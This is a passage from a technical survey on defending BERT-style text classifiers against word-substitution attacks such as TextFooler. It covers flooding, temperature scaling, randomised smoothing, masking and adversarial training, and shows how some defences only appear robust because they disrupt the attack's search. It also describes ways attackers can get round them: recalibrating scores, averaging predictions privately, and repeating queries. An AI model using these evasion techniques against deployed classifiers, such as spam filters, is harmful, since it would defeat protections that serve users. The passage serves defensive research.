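How much smoothing a classifier needs depends on the dataset. With $\alpha = 0.1$, TextFooler's success rate falls to 78.4% on AG News but only to 98.0% on Yelp. Yang and colleagues found no further improvement above $\alpha = 0.45$. Smoothing can also make a classifier easier to attack. For ALBERT on SST-2, it raised BAE's success rate from 60.2% to 65.0%.

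### Keeping the loss above a floor

Flooding leaves the targets alone and stops the training loss from settling below a chosen level $b$. Ishida and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to reduce overfitting. The network trains on

$$\tilde{L} = |L - b| + b.$$

This equals the ordinary loss unless the ordinary loss falls below the flood level $b$. The gradient then changes sign, so the next update raises the loss again. Setting $b = 0.1$, for example, keeps the typical probability of the correct label near $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%.

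Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, argue that this back-and-forth also makes the network more robust. Suppose one update of step size $\eta$ lowers the loss and the next raises it. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to them, the two steps together give approximately

$$\theta \;\to\; \theta - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \|g(\theta)\|^2.$$

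The first-order terms cancel, and the remaining terms move the weights toward a region where the loss is flat. The derivation treats both steps as if they used the same batch of texts. It also concerns changes to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the input, so the evidence for a link to word substitutions comes from experiments.

The flood level $b$ is hard to choose. Liu and colleagues set it using a measure they call gradient accordance. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on one group of texts, whose gradient is $g_1$, changes the loss on another group, whose gradient is $g_2$, by about $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$. While $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is positive on average, learning from one group helps with the other. Once the average turns negative, the network has started to fit some texts at the expense of others, and Liu and colleagues set $b$ to the training loss around that point. On SST-2,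 the level chosen this way gave 34.9% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 26.4% for a search over flood levels 0.01 apart.

The next table shows BERT's accuracy under attack. For each test, the middle column gives the best result from up to three adversarial training methods that shift embeddings. In QNLI, BERT judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases.

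| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary | Best adversarial training | Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 24.5% | 29.5% | 40.5% |
| | BERT-Attack | 20.3% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 20.5% | 39.7% | 42.4% |
| | BERT-Attack | 6.5% | 32.8% | 27.4% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 10.8% | 19.6% | 34.9% |
| | BERT-Attack | 8.8% | 14.4% | 27.7% |
| QNLI | TextFooler | 5.3% | 28.1% | 27.9% |
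| | BERT-Attack | 3.5% | 24.0% | 26.2% |
| MRPC | TextFooler | 6.4% | 8.2% | 19.9% |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.4% | 11.5% | 19.4% |

Liu and colleagues say the method takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning and can be 2 to 15 times faster than adversarial training. Their timings for plain flooding support the first claim, since an epoch took 2% to 5% longer than in ordinary training. The three adversarial training methods took 3.4 to 5.2 times as long as flooding. InfoBERT, which adds penalties based on information theory, was the slowest, taking 8 to 18 times as long as flooding.

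Later results contradict these robustness gains. In Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark, Flooding-X was among the weakest defences, with only 11.6% accuracy for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler. They argue that flooding stops a network from learning fine distinctions between labels. Training length could also explain the difference. Flooding has no effect until the loss falls to $b$, and Liu and colleagues saw the steepest gains from the seventh of ten epochs onward. Wang and Lin trained for only four epochs, on a version of SST-2 with about a tenth as many texts, so the loss may have spent little time below $b$. If so, the defence is sensitive to its training settings, which makes it hard to rely on.

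### Dividing the scores by a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every score by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. The effect on the finished classifier depends on when the defender changes the temperature. To assign 99% probability to one label in a two-label task, a network needs a gap of 4.6 between the labels' scores at $T = 1$, but 46 at $T = 10$. Training at a high temperature therefore softens the probabilities but pushes the scores much further apart. If the defender sets the temperature back to 1 after training, the classifier reports almost complete certainty.

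In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show that extreme certainty can make a classifier look robust when it isn't. They took trained classifiers built on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and divided the scores by a temperature far below 1. On AG News, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

The change cannot have made the classifier more robust. Dividing all scores by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest, so every text keeps its label. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which studies classifiers that screen text for language models, likewise notes that with a fixed threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling can neither create nor remove a label flip between paraphrases. Like AdvFooler's noise, the sharpened scores only make it harder for an attacker to find texts that fool the classifier.

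### How a score of 0.9999 hides a weakness

Take the invented review again and suppose "positive" leads "negative" by 2.3. The table shows the probability of "positive" at three temperatures.

| Version | Margin | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.25$ | $T = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 0.9089 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| "smart" for "clever" | 2.1 | 0.8909 | 0.9998 | 1.0000 |
| "sharp" for "clever" | 1.3 | 0.7858 | 0.9945 | 1.0000 |
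| "sharp" and "good" | −0.2 | 0.4502 | 0.3100 | 0.0180 |

"Sharp" removes more than 40% of the margin. At $T = 1$ it lowers the probability by 0.12, so the attack can identify it as a useful word. At $T = 0.25$ it lowers the probability by only 0.005. At $T = 0.05$ the probabilities for the first three versions differ so little that single-precision arithmetic, common in neural networks, stores all three as exactly 1. A greedy attack then has no basis for keeping "sharp" and never reaches the pair, which flips the label at every temperature.

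Raina and colleagues describe the problem as a noisy search signal. On MR, they compared how TextFooler ranked each text's words on the original classifier and on the sharpened one. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. MR has only two labels, so the probability of the correct label always rises with the margin, and changing the temperature would not reorder the words in exact arithmetic. Rounding therefore probably explains most of the disagreement.

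### Recalibrating before the attack

A tester can undo the effect by choosing a new temperature. Raina and colleagues take a set of labelled texts and find the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i; T).$$

They run the attack on the rescaled classifier, whose scores change visibly with each word, and then give the resulting texts to the original classifier. The next table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on MR under TextFooler. PGD is an adversarial training method that shifts embeddings.

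| Training | Average confidence | Original scores | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, scores sharpened afterwards | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

The last row shows how this can happen by accident. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that had shown promise on images, seemed to triple DeBERTa's accuracy under attack. Raina and colleagues traced the gain to one step that rescales the gradient to a fixed length before every update. Gradients normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, but with a fixed length, the updates probably keep driving the scores apart long after the network has learned the texts. Adding the same step to ordinary training or PGD produced the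 same false gain.

Testing DDi-AT with texts built to fool another model would have missed the problem. When Raina and colleagues used TextFooler to build texts against the ordinary classifier, DDi-AT still classified 52.5% of them correctly.

Extremely low confidence can also mislead an attack's search, though less strongly. A temperature high enough to put every prediction near 50.00007% raised accuracy from 17.8% to 21.0% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 32.2% under DeepWordBug, which edits characters. Ordinary recalibration failed here, so Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature at which DeepWordBug did the most damage. This lowered accuracy to 17.8% under TextFooler and 22.0% under DeepWordBug. The direct search needs many more queries, which an online service could notice and block.

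Label smoothing is less exposed to this problem because its targets discourage near-certain predictions, and because a moderate change in the scale of the scores cannot reorder TextFooler's choices on two-label tasks. Yang and colleagues report no recalibrated results, but their gains against TextFooler on SST-2 and Yelp probably don't come from that scale.

### What remains of high-temperature training

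Raina and colleagues also propose high-temperature training as a defence, and the recalibration test matters most for this method. They trained DeBERTa on MR at $T = 200$ and normalised the gradients to protect clean accuracy.

| Test | $T = 1$, recalibrated | $T = 200$, original scores | $T = 200$, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| BAE | 32.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
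| TextFooler | 18.8% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| PWWS | 21.4% | 61.0% | 31.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1% | 67.2% | 35.2% |

High-temperature training seems to add 38 points of accuracy under TextFooler, but only eight remain after recalibration. Those eight are better evidence of real robustness. Accuracy rose under all four attacks, although training used no texts from any of them. BERT and RoBERTa also gained six points each under TextFooler with $T = 100$.

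Combining the method with PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.7% to 24.6%. Raina and colleagues also report gains with three other kinds of adversarial training, but in those cases the figures for $T = 1$ are exactly the same as those for training without normalised gradients, so two settings may have changed at once. When the training data included texts produced by DeepWordBug, the higher temperature improved accuracy under the three other attacks but slightly lowered it under DeepWordBug.

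Results on other datasets are less consistent. The table gives DeBERTa's recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler. On CoLA, the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and on Emotion, it sorts tweets into six emotions.

| Dataset | $T = 1$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 20$ | $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 18.8% | 23.2% | 23.1% | 24.8% |
| CoLA | 5.4% | 9.2% | – | 9.0% |
| QNLI | 20.7% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
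| MRPC | 38.8% | 43.9% | – | 35.6% |
| Emotion | 6.5% | – | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| AG News, 10,000 training texts | 32.3% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 30.3% |
| AG News, all training texts | 29.5% | – | 23.5% | – |

On the full AG News dataset, high-temperature training made the classifier easier to attack. On MRPC, it improved robustness at $T = 10$ but reduced it at $T = 100$. Many of these differences are no larger than the spread between repeated training runs, which was 4.6 points for MR at $T = 200$. A defender would have to tune the temperature on each dataset and might find no value that helps.

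It is also unclear why the method works when it does. Raina and colleagues suggest that wider gaps between scores are harder for an attack to cross. But multiplying every score by 100 widens the gaps and increases the effect of every word by the same factor, so the attack is no harder. Any real gain must come from something else that changes during training, and they leave that question open. For images, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports much greater robustness to gradient-based attacks after high-temperature training. That result needs the same check, because extreme scores can disrupt those attacks too.

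### A temperature that follows uncertainty

Wang and Lin call the fixed-temperature method TTSO, for training-time temperature scaling optimisation, and propose a variant, TTSO++. It gives each text its own temperature,

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

with $T_{\text{base}} = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, where $\alpha$ is now a scaling factor. The entropy $H$ is zero when the network puts all its probability on one label and highest when all labels are equally likely. The formula therefore gives uncertain texts a higher temperature. One passage in the paper describes the opposite rule, but the formula and the later discussion agree.

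With two labels, $H$ is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so the temperature ranges only from 10 to 10.35. TTSO++ nevertheless beat TTSO in all 24 of the benchmark's main comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. These gains are too consistent to put down to chance, but a temperature change of at most 3.5% would be a surprising cause. Repeated training runs, or training with a fixed temperature of 10.35, would help show whether the entropy term matters.

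A larger doubt is that much of the advantage reported for TTSO and TTSO++ may disappear once a tester rescales the model's scores. Wang and Lin credit the methods' success to correcting the misleading confidence that Raina and colleagues described, but they report no results after recalibration. With TTSO at $T = 10$, they measured 47.8% accuracy for DeBERTa on MR under TextFooler. At the same temperature, and with the same dataset and attack, Raina and colleagues measured 23.2% after recalibration. The two teams used different versions of DeBERTa, but Wang and Lin's was weaker without a defence, at 9.9% compared with 17.8%.

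## Averaging predictions over randomly altered copies

Randomised smoothing combines a classifier's predictions over many randomly altered copies of a text. If only a few copies still contain the attacker's harmful combination of words, the others outweigh them. The apparent benefit depends heavily on how the defender combines the predictions and what the attacker can observe.

### Three ways to alter a text

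*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes each copy by replacing every word of the text with a random pick from that word's list of related words. To build the list, it links the word to its synonyms, those synonyms to their own synonyms, and so on, then keeps the 100 linked words closest to the original in an embedding space. These lists are separate from the attacker's synonym sets. The method works because the lists of two synonyms overlap. If the lists for "clever" and "sharp" share 80 of their 100 words, 80% of the picks for either word come from those shared words, so the network receives a similar mix of copies whichever word the text contains.

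RanMASK instead replaces a fixed share of the words, chosen at random for each copy, with BERT's symbol for a missing word (Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*). It needs no synonym list and treats a misspelling like any other changed word. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank texts.

Sample Shielding deletes words. In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) draw 100 samples that each keep a random 30% of the text. The method works with an existing classifier, whereas SAFER and RanMASK also train the network on altered texts so that it can handle them.

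There are two common ways to combine the results. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the copies of a text, $s_j(z_i)$ the network's score for label $j$ on copy $i$, and $f(z_i)$ the label it predicts for that copy. The defender can average the scores or count votes:

$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_j(z_i), \qquad v_j = \frac{\text{number of copies with } f(z_i) = j}{n}.$$

In both cases, the method picks the label with the highest value. The original versions of SAFER, RanMASK and Sample Shielding all use votes, and the proofs for SAFER and RanMASK are about voting.

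### Ten copies of one review

Suppose an attacker changes the invented review to "A charming film with a sharp script and a good cast", and "sharp" and "good" together make the classifier label it negative. The defender makes 10 copies and hides five of the 11 words in each. In the table, a dash stands for a hidden word, and the margin is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative".

| Copy | Margin | Vote |
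|---|---|---|
| – charming film – a sharp – and – – cast | 0.9 | positive |
| A – film with – – script – a good – | 0.3 | positive |
| – – film – a sharp script – – good cast | −0.6 | negative |
| A charming – with – – script and – – cast | 1.1 | positive |
| – charming film with – – – and – good cast | 0.8 | positive |
| A – – with a sharp script – a – – | 0.2 | positive |
| – – film with – sharp – and a good – | −0.7 | negative |
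| A charming film – a – script – – – cast | 1.2 | positive |
| – charming – – – sharp script and – good cast | −0.1 | negative |
| – – film with a – – – a good cast | 0.4 | positive |

Only three copies contain both "sharp" and "good", and the classifier labels those three negative. It labels the other seven positive, and the review's average margin is 0.35, so voting and averaging both restore the correct label.

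An attacker learns different things from the two methods, however. Suppose the attacker now replaces "charming" with "lovely", which lowers the margin by 0.05 in each of the five copies where the word is visible. Across the same ten copies, the average margin falls from 0.35 to 0.325, so the attacker can see that the swap helped. The vote stays at 7 to 3 because no copy's predicted label changes.

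### Why hidden words lose influence

A word can affect a copy's label only if it is visible there. If a text has $h$ words and each copy shows $k$ of them, a given word is visible in a share $k/h$ of the copies. Two given words are visible together in a share

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{h(h-1)},$$

which falls roughly with the square of $k/h$. Masking therefore weakens attacks that need several words to act together more than it weakens single words. As Zeng and colleagues point out, a copy that retains only some of the attacker's words is often not enough to fool the classifier.

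Masking also hides the writer's own words. *MaskPure* (2024), which proposes a related defence, reports RanMASK's accuracy on AG News at different masking rates. The next table lists those figures beside the formula's results for an average text of 44 words.

| Words hidden | Words visible | Copies showing both of two changed words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26 | 34.4% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 22 | 24.4% | 95.7% |
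| 60% | 18 | 16.2% | 95.7% |
| 70% | 13 | 8.2% | 94.5% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.8% | 92.0% |
| 90% | 4 | 0.6% | 91.1% |

A classifier can still sort news texts with 91% accuracy from copies containing only about four words, probably because topics are easy to recognise from a few names and nouns. Accuracy would fall more on film reviews whose verdict depends on one phrase.

Heavy masking also protects less when the attacker changes many words. Under the benchmark's limit, an attacker can change about 13 words in an average AG News text. If each masked copy leaves four words visible, 77% of copies would then contain at least one changed word, though usually only one or two.

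SAFER has a similar trade-off. When Ye and colleagues varied the length of the replacement lists for a convolutional network on IMDB, clean accuracy was 88.5% with 20 words per list, 88.1% with 100, 84.8% with 250 and 67.5% with 1,000. Longer lists overlap more, but they also include words that don't mean the same thing as the original.

A defender has to choose the masking rate carefully. Hoang and colleagues cut RanMASK's rate on AG News from 90% to 30% and retrained the network at the new rate. Clean accuracy rose, but they still concluded that RanMASK gives up more accuracy for its robustness than other defences.

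### Votes against averaged scores

For their main comparison, Li and colleagues averaged the network's scores over the copies. They then repeated the AG News test using votes instead of average scores. The table shows BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Averaged scores | Votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | – | – |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 |
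| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 |

RanMASK with 5% masking shows most clearly how much the method of combining predictions matters. It hides about two words of an average text, so two changed words both remain visible in 91% of the copies. Averaging the scores gains only 2.4 points over undefended BERT, as expected from such a small change. Voting gains 49.5 points with the same copies and network.

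Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attack searches for words to replace. TextFooler changes a word only if some replacement lowers the correct label's score. Lightly altered copies of a text are so similar that the classifier gives nearly all of them the same label, and that label's share of the votes stays close to 100% until the text is near the point where its label flips. Most of the useful replacements therefore appear to have no effect, and the attack skips those words.

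The vote can hide the effect of a word swap from the attacker. Suppose a swap lowers the chance that a copy votes correctly from 99.9% to 99.5%. With 100 copies, the vote is unanimous 90% of the time before the swap and 61% of the time after it. In 55% of cases, both votes are unanimous and the attacker cannot tell that the swap helped. Dividing the scores by a very low temperature has a similar effect, and it also raised accuracy under TextFooler without changing any label.

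This also explains why voting helps less at 90% masking. Copies with only four visible words differ a lot, and the classifier often labels them differently. The vote share therefore changes as the attacker substitutes words, and the attacker can again use it to guide the search.

The averaged figures are therefore better evidence of robustness. SAFER's gain of 12.7 points under TextFooler is modest but probably mostly real, whereas most of the further 46.8 points arose because the attack's search stalled. Li and colleagues recommend using averaged scores to show that a new defence works, because they knew of no effective attack on votes.

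### When a system returns only labels

A reasonable reply to this criticism is that many deployed classifiers return only a label, so TextFooler, which needs scores, cannot be used against them. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, accept that votes can give a false impression of robustness, and they use averaged scores in their main comparison. But they also argue that voting is a practical defence against attacks that rely on scores. With their method, switching from averages to votes raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 63.2% to 85.4% on AG News and from 56.4% to 77.2% on IMDB.

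The reply does not cover the label-only attack described earlier, which never uses scores and so is not hindered by hiding them. Random copies may still hinder it, because a text near the boundary can receive different labels on different draws, but the attacker can repeat a query to see which label is more common. Neither Li and colleagues nor Moon and colleagues ran a label-only attack, so their results don't show how much of voting's advantage would remain against one.

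An attacker with a copy of the network can also get around the vote by averaging the scores privately to guide the search, then submitting only the finished text. A text that fools the average will usually fool the vote too, since both summarise the same predictions. Against this attacker, SAFER's 31.8% is probably a better estimate than its 78.6%.

A voting defence can therefore be useful for a service that keeps its model private, returns only labels and limits queries. Its result under TextFooler should not be compared directly with that of a defence that returns confidence scores, because the two attackers have different information.

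### A lucky draw for the attacker

Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Rusert and Srinivasan assume that the attacker has a copy of the classifier, searches privately, and submits one finished text to a website. In one test the attacker's copy included Sample Shielding with 30 samples and a majority vote. They measured accuracy when the search ended, and again after the website drew new samples from the finished text. The table gives the results for BERT on 100 texts per dataset.

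| Dataset | Attack | When the search ended | After a new draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 48% | 81% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 38% | 82% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 18% | 80% |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 31% | 80% |

An attack can report success on a text that the classifier usually labels correctly, because the attack stops at the first wrong label. Suppose the vote on a text is wrong 2% of the time. Over 100 queries, the chance of at least one wrong vote is 87%, so the attack will probably report success, even though a new draw gives the correct label 98% of the time.

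The higher figures fairly measure robustness only against an attacker who stops at the first success and submits once. A more careful attacker would repeat the vote on each promising text and keep searching until the wrong label came up most of the time. An attacker who can submit a text many times doesn't need to do that, because one wrong vote may get a spam message through.

Another result suggests that the attacks used the attacker's knowledge poorly. For an LSTM on IMDB, TextFooler succeeded on 25% of texts when the attacker did not know about Sample Shielding, but on only 5% when the attacker did. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so a well-designed attack should not do worse with it. Rusert and Srinivasan attribute the drop to misleading feedback from the random samples. The two tests used different numbers of texts and samples, but the gap in success rates is too large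 for the 5% to be a convincing estimate of what an informed attacker could achieve.

How well Sample Shielding works also depends on whether it samples words or whole sentences. On AG News texts that TextFooler had altered to fool unprotected BERT, BERT with Sample Shielding was 75.5% accurate when sampling words and 29.6% when sampling sentences. Short news texts have too few sentences to provide varied samples. On IMDB, sampling sentences gave slightly higher accuracy than sampling words (78.1% compared with 74.4%) and preserved clean accuracy better. The clean accuracy figures need some caution because unprotected BERT scored 99.6% on the AG News sample, about five points higher than in most other studies.

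### RSMI: noise and targeted masking

RSMI, a method by Moon and colleagues, adds random noise to the output of three or four layers on every pass and masks selected words in the input. To choose which words to mask, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, using the network's own prediction as the label. Words with large gradients have the most influence on the result, and Moon and colleagues expect many of the attacker's words to be among them.

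RSMI predicts in two stages. It first hides the two to four most influential words and classifies the masked text five times, with new noise each time. If enough of the five predictions agree, RSMI returns that label. With the published settings, apparently all five must agree. Otherwise, RSMI makes 50 new copies, each hiding a random selection of the influential words, and combines their predictions. This design relies on altered texts being less likely than clean ones to produce agreement.

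The next table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler at TextAttack's default settings, with averaged scores in the second stage.

| Dataset | Undefended | SAFER | RSMI, noise only | RSMI, noise and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 16.8% | 46.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| IMDB | 5.9% | 23.8% | 34.9% | 56.4% |

Clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.7% on AG News and rose from 90.6% to 92.2% on IMDB. Noise accounts for most of the gain on AG News, while masking matters much more for long reviews.

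Some of this gain may still come from disrupting the attacker's search. Moon and colleagues replaced votes with averages only in the second stage, so a unanimous first vote could still hide small changes from the attacker. For RoBERTa on AG News, the two-stage procedure raised accuracy under TextFooler from 64% to 74.1%. They attribute the increase to the attack having more difficulty finding the best direction of change. An attacker who repeats each query might recover part of the gain, as happened with AdvFooler's noise.

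Their study of random masking is more direct evidence of the same problem. They removed the noise and the two-stage procedure, hid randomly chosen words, and averaged predictions over different numbers of copies. The table shows attack success rates.

| Words hidden | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 90.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
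| 4 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 82.6% |

The attack succeeded more often when the classifier averaged its predictions over more copies, because an average over 50 copies varies less between queries and gives the search more consistent feedback. More copies should have made the attack less successful if averaging made the classifier more robust. Moon and colleagues conclude that random masking mostly obscured the attack's feedback. Their test hid at most five words, so it does not rule out a real benefit from RanMASK's much heavier masking.

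### The price of many copies

Li and colleagues used 100 copies per text on AG News, so classifying the 7,600 test texts once takes 760,000 passes through the network. The 25,000 IMDB test reviews, with 16 copies each, take 400,000 passes. Testing the defence against attacks takes even more computation. TextFooler made an average of 350 queries per AG News text against SAFER, or about 35,000 passes for each attacked text, compared with 317 for undefended BERT. A graphics processor can handle many copies at once, so the running time need not grow in proportion to the number of copies, but the amount of computation does.

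Using fewer copies makes the result less reliable. Suppose the classifier would give the correct label to 60% of all possible copies of a text and one other label to the rest. In a vote over 16 random copies, the correct label would lose 14% of the time and tie another 14%. With 100 copies, it would lose less than 2% of the time. In tests of Sample Shielding with an LSTM, accuracy levelled off at around 90 samples for IMDB and 50 for AG News.

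RSMI saves computation by making the 50 extra copies only when the first five predictions disagree. On a set of question and sentence pairs, it took 3.5 times as long as an ordinary classifier to make predictions and 1.9 times as long to train. The same comparison lists SAFER's prediction time as equal to an ordinary classifier's, so SAFER cannot have been timed with many copies per text. If SAFER's accuracy figures in that study also come from a single copy, they may not represent the method as its developers intended it.

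### Masking suspicious words in one pass

*Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies a text without making randomly altered copies of it. The method first trains the classifier on texts with mask symbols inserted at the start, equal in number to 20% of the text's length. The network learns to handle the symbol while every original word stays in place.

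At prediction time, the method looks up how often each word piece occurs in the training data and replaces the rarest 20% with the mask symbol. It then classifies the text once. It masks rare word pieces because many attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. For example, it would likely mask "inordinately", which BERT-Attack substituted for "highly" in an earlier example.

The rule finds most of the changed word pieces, but it also hides many innocent ones. For texts altered by TextFooler:

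| Dataset | Changed pieces hidden | Share of hidden pieces that were changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.8% | 81% | 82.3% |
| IMDB | 88.8% | 31% | 76.3% |
| SST-2 | 69.1% | 64% | 63.3% |

On IMDB, more than two-thirds of the hidden pieces came from the original text, yet clean accuracy was 91.9%, slightly above the undefended classifier's 91.4%. The choice of which words to hide matters, because hiding the same share at random gave only 60.7% accuracy on the altered AG News texts. The method is also fast. Looking up frequencies and classifying the test set took 3.9 seconds on AG News, compared with 2.8 for ordinary BERT, and 10.8 seconds on IMDB, compared with 5.8.

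However, the accuracy figures come from an easier test than the benchmark's. Yang and colleagues evaluated the defence on 1,000 texts from attacks that had already succeeded, and took most of the scores for rival defences from other papers. Their figure for undefended BERT under TextFooler on AG News is 19.1%, the same as in the benchmark. BERT would score zero on texts that had all fooled it, so this figure must come from a different test. When they compared three ways of finding suspicious words, the IMDB texts contained almost the same number of changed pieces each time, which suggests that they reused one set of prepared texts.

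If so, the attacks never searched for words that would fool the defended classifier. An attacker who could query it might find that common replacement words are not masked. In the earlier example where BERT-Attack replaced "some" with "many", a rule based on rarity would be unlikely to mask "many".

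## Adversarial training on words and on embeddings

For word substitutions, the ideal form of adversarial training would lower the loss on the most harmful allowed version of each text. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y\big) \right],$$

where the inner step searches the allowed versions $B(x)$ instead of a range of embedding shifts. If the highest loss for a text is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct label has more than half the probability on every allowed version, so no substitution can change the prediction.

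The inner step takes a lot of computation because each text has so many possible versions. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, estimate that an average IMDB review has about $2 \times 10^{64}$, even with 3.6 synonyms per replaceable word. Gradients don't reliably predict the effect of swapping one word for another, so the attack has to test the replacements themselves. Running BERT-Attack just once over the IMDB training reviews would take days. The model's weights also change with every update, so an altered text that was effective early in training may not be later.

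Researchers have reduced this computation by searching less thoroughly for adversarial texts, by shifting embeddings instead of replacing words, and by training on the region between a word's synonyms.

### Training on substituted texts

Fixed augmentation runs the attack only once. The defender trains a classifier, attacks it using the training texts, and then trains a new classifier on both the original and altered texts. Discrete adversarial training instead attacks the current classifier at every training step. In Ivgi and Berant's version, each batch is half original texts and half newly altered ones.

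They used TextFooler and their own attack, BFF, which keeps a list of partly altered texts and always continues from the one with the lowest probability for the correct label. If further changes to that text don't help, BFF can return to one it passed over, unlike a greedy search. The table shows results for BERT on IMDB. The third column gives the share of texts that survived both attacks, each limited to 2,000 queries.

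| Altered training texts | Clean accuracy | Under both attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 41.2% | 1× |
| 1 random version per text, fixed | 93.5% | 50.3% | 1.5× |
| 8 random versions per text, fixed | 93.8% | 60.9% | 8× |
| TextFooler, fixed | 93.4% | 49.0% | 56× |
| BFF, fixed | 93.7% | 54.3% | 60× |
| TextFooler, renewed at every step | 93.8% | 67.4% | 58× |
| BFF, renewed at every step | 94.2% | 78.9% | 271× |

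One random set of synonym swaps per review did slightly better than fixed augmentation with TextFooler and took a small fraction of the computing time. Renewing the TextFooler texts at every step took about as long as generating them once but added 18 points, so attacking the current network clearly helps. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, random swaps did worse than fixed TextFooler texts: one random version per text gave 52.2%, compared with 61.5% for TextFooler.

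Some of the robustness transferred to other attacks. Training with renewed BFF texts raised accuracy on IMDB from 54.1% to 81.9% under a genetic attack that was not used in training. Fixed augmentation with TextFooler raised accuracy by seven points under TextFooler but by less than three under the genetic attack. But all these attacks used the same synonym dictionary and followed the same rules, so the results show that robustness can transfer between search methods, but not whether it transfers between word lists. Ivgi and Berant did not test BERT-Attack, which takes its candidates from a language model.

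*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) describes A2T ("attacking to training"), an attack designed to make each search faster. A2T ranks words by the gradient instead of by deleting them one at a time, checks meaning with a small sentence encoder, and stops after 200 queries during training. In a timing test, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760, and A2T took 5,988. The defender trains normally for one epoch, then generates altered versions of part of the training set before each of three more epochs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, also used gradients to choose synonyms and report an attack about 20 times faster than earlier ones.

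The next table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training.

| Attack | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, A2T | MR, ordinary | MR, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

On IMDB, the defence also helped against all four other attacks, but on the single sentences of MR it hardly helped against any except the particle swarm attack. A2T can change at most 10% of the words, or about two in a 20-word sentence, and must replace them with close synonyms. TextFooler's usual rules are much looser, so training probably included few changes like TextFooler's.

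Measured transfer also depends on whether the attack is rerun against the trained classifier. The A2T-trained classifier correctly labelled 94.0% of a set of IMDB texts with which TextFooler had fooled ordinary BERT. But when TextFooler searched for new substitutions against the trained classifier, the classifier correctly labelled only 34.0% of the texts it attempted to alter.

A variant of A2T takes its candidate replacements from BERT's masked language model. Training with this variant lowered the BAE attack's success rate on SNLI from 76.7% to 60.9%, while training with A2T's synonyms lowered it only to 75.9%. The BERT variant also reduced clean accuracy on SNLI from 90.3% to 87.9%. Masked language models often propose words that change the meaning, so this training probably teaches the classifier some wrong labels.

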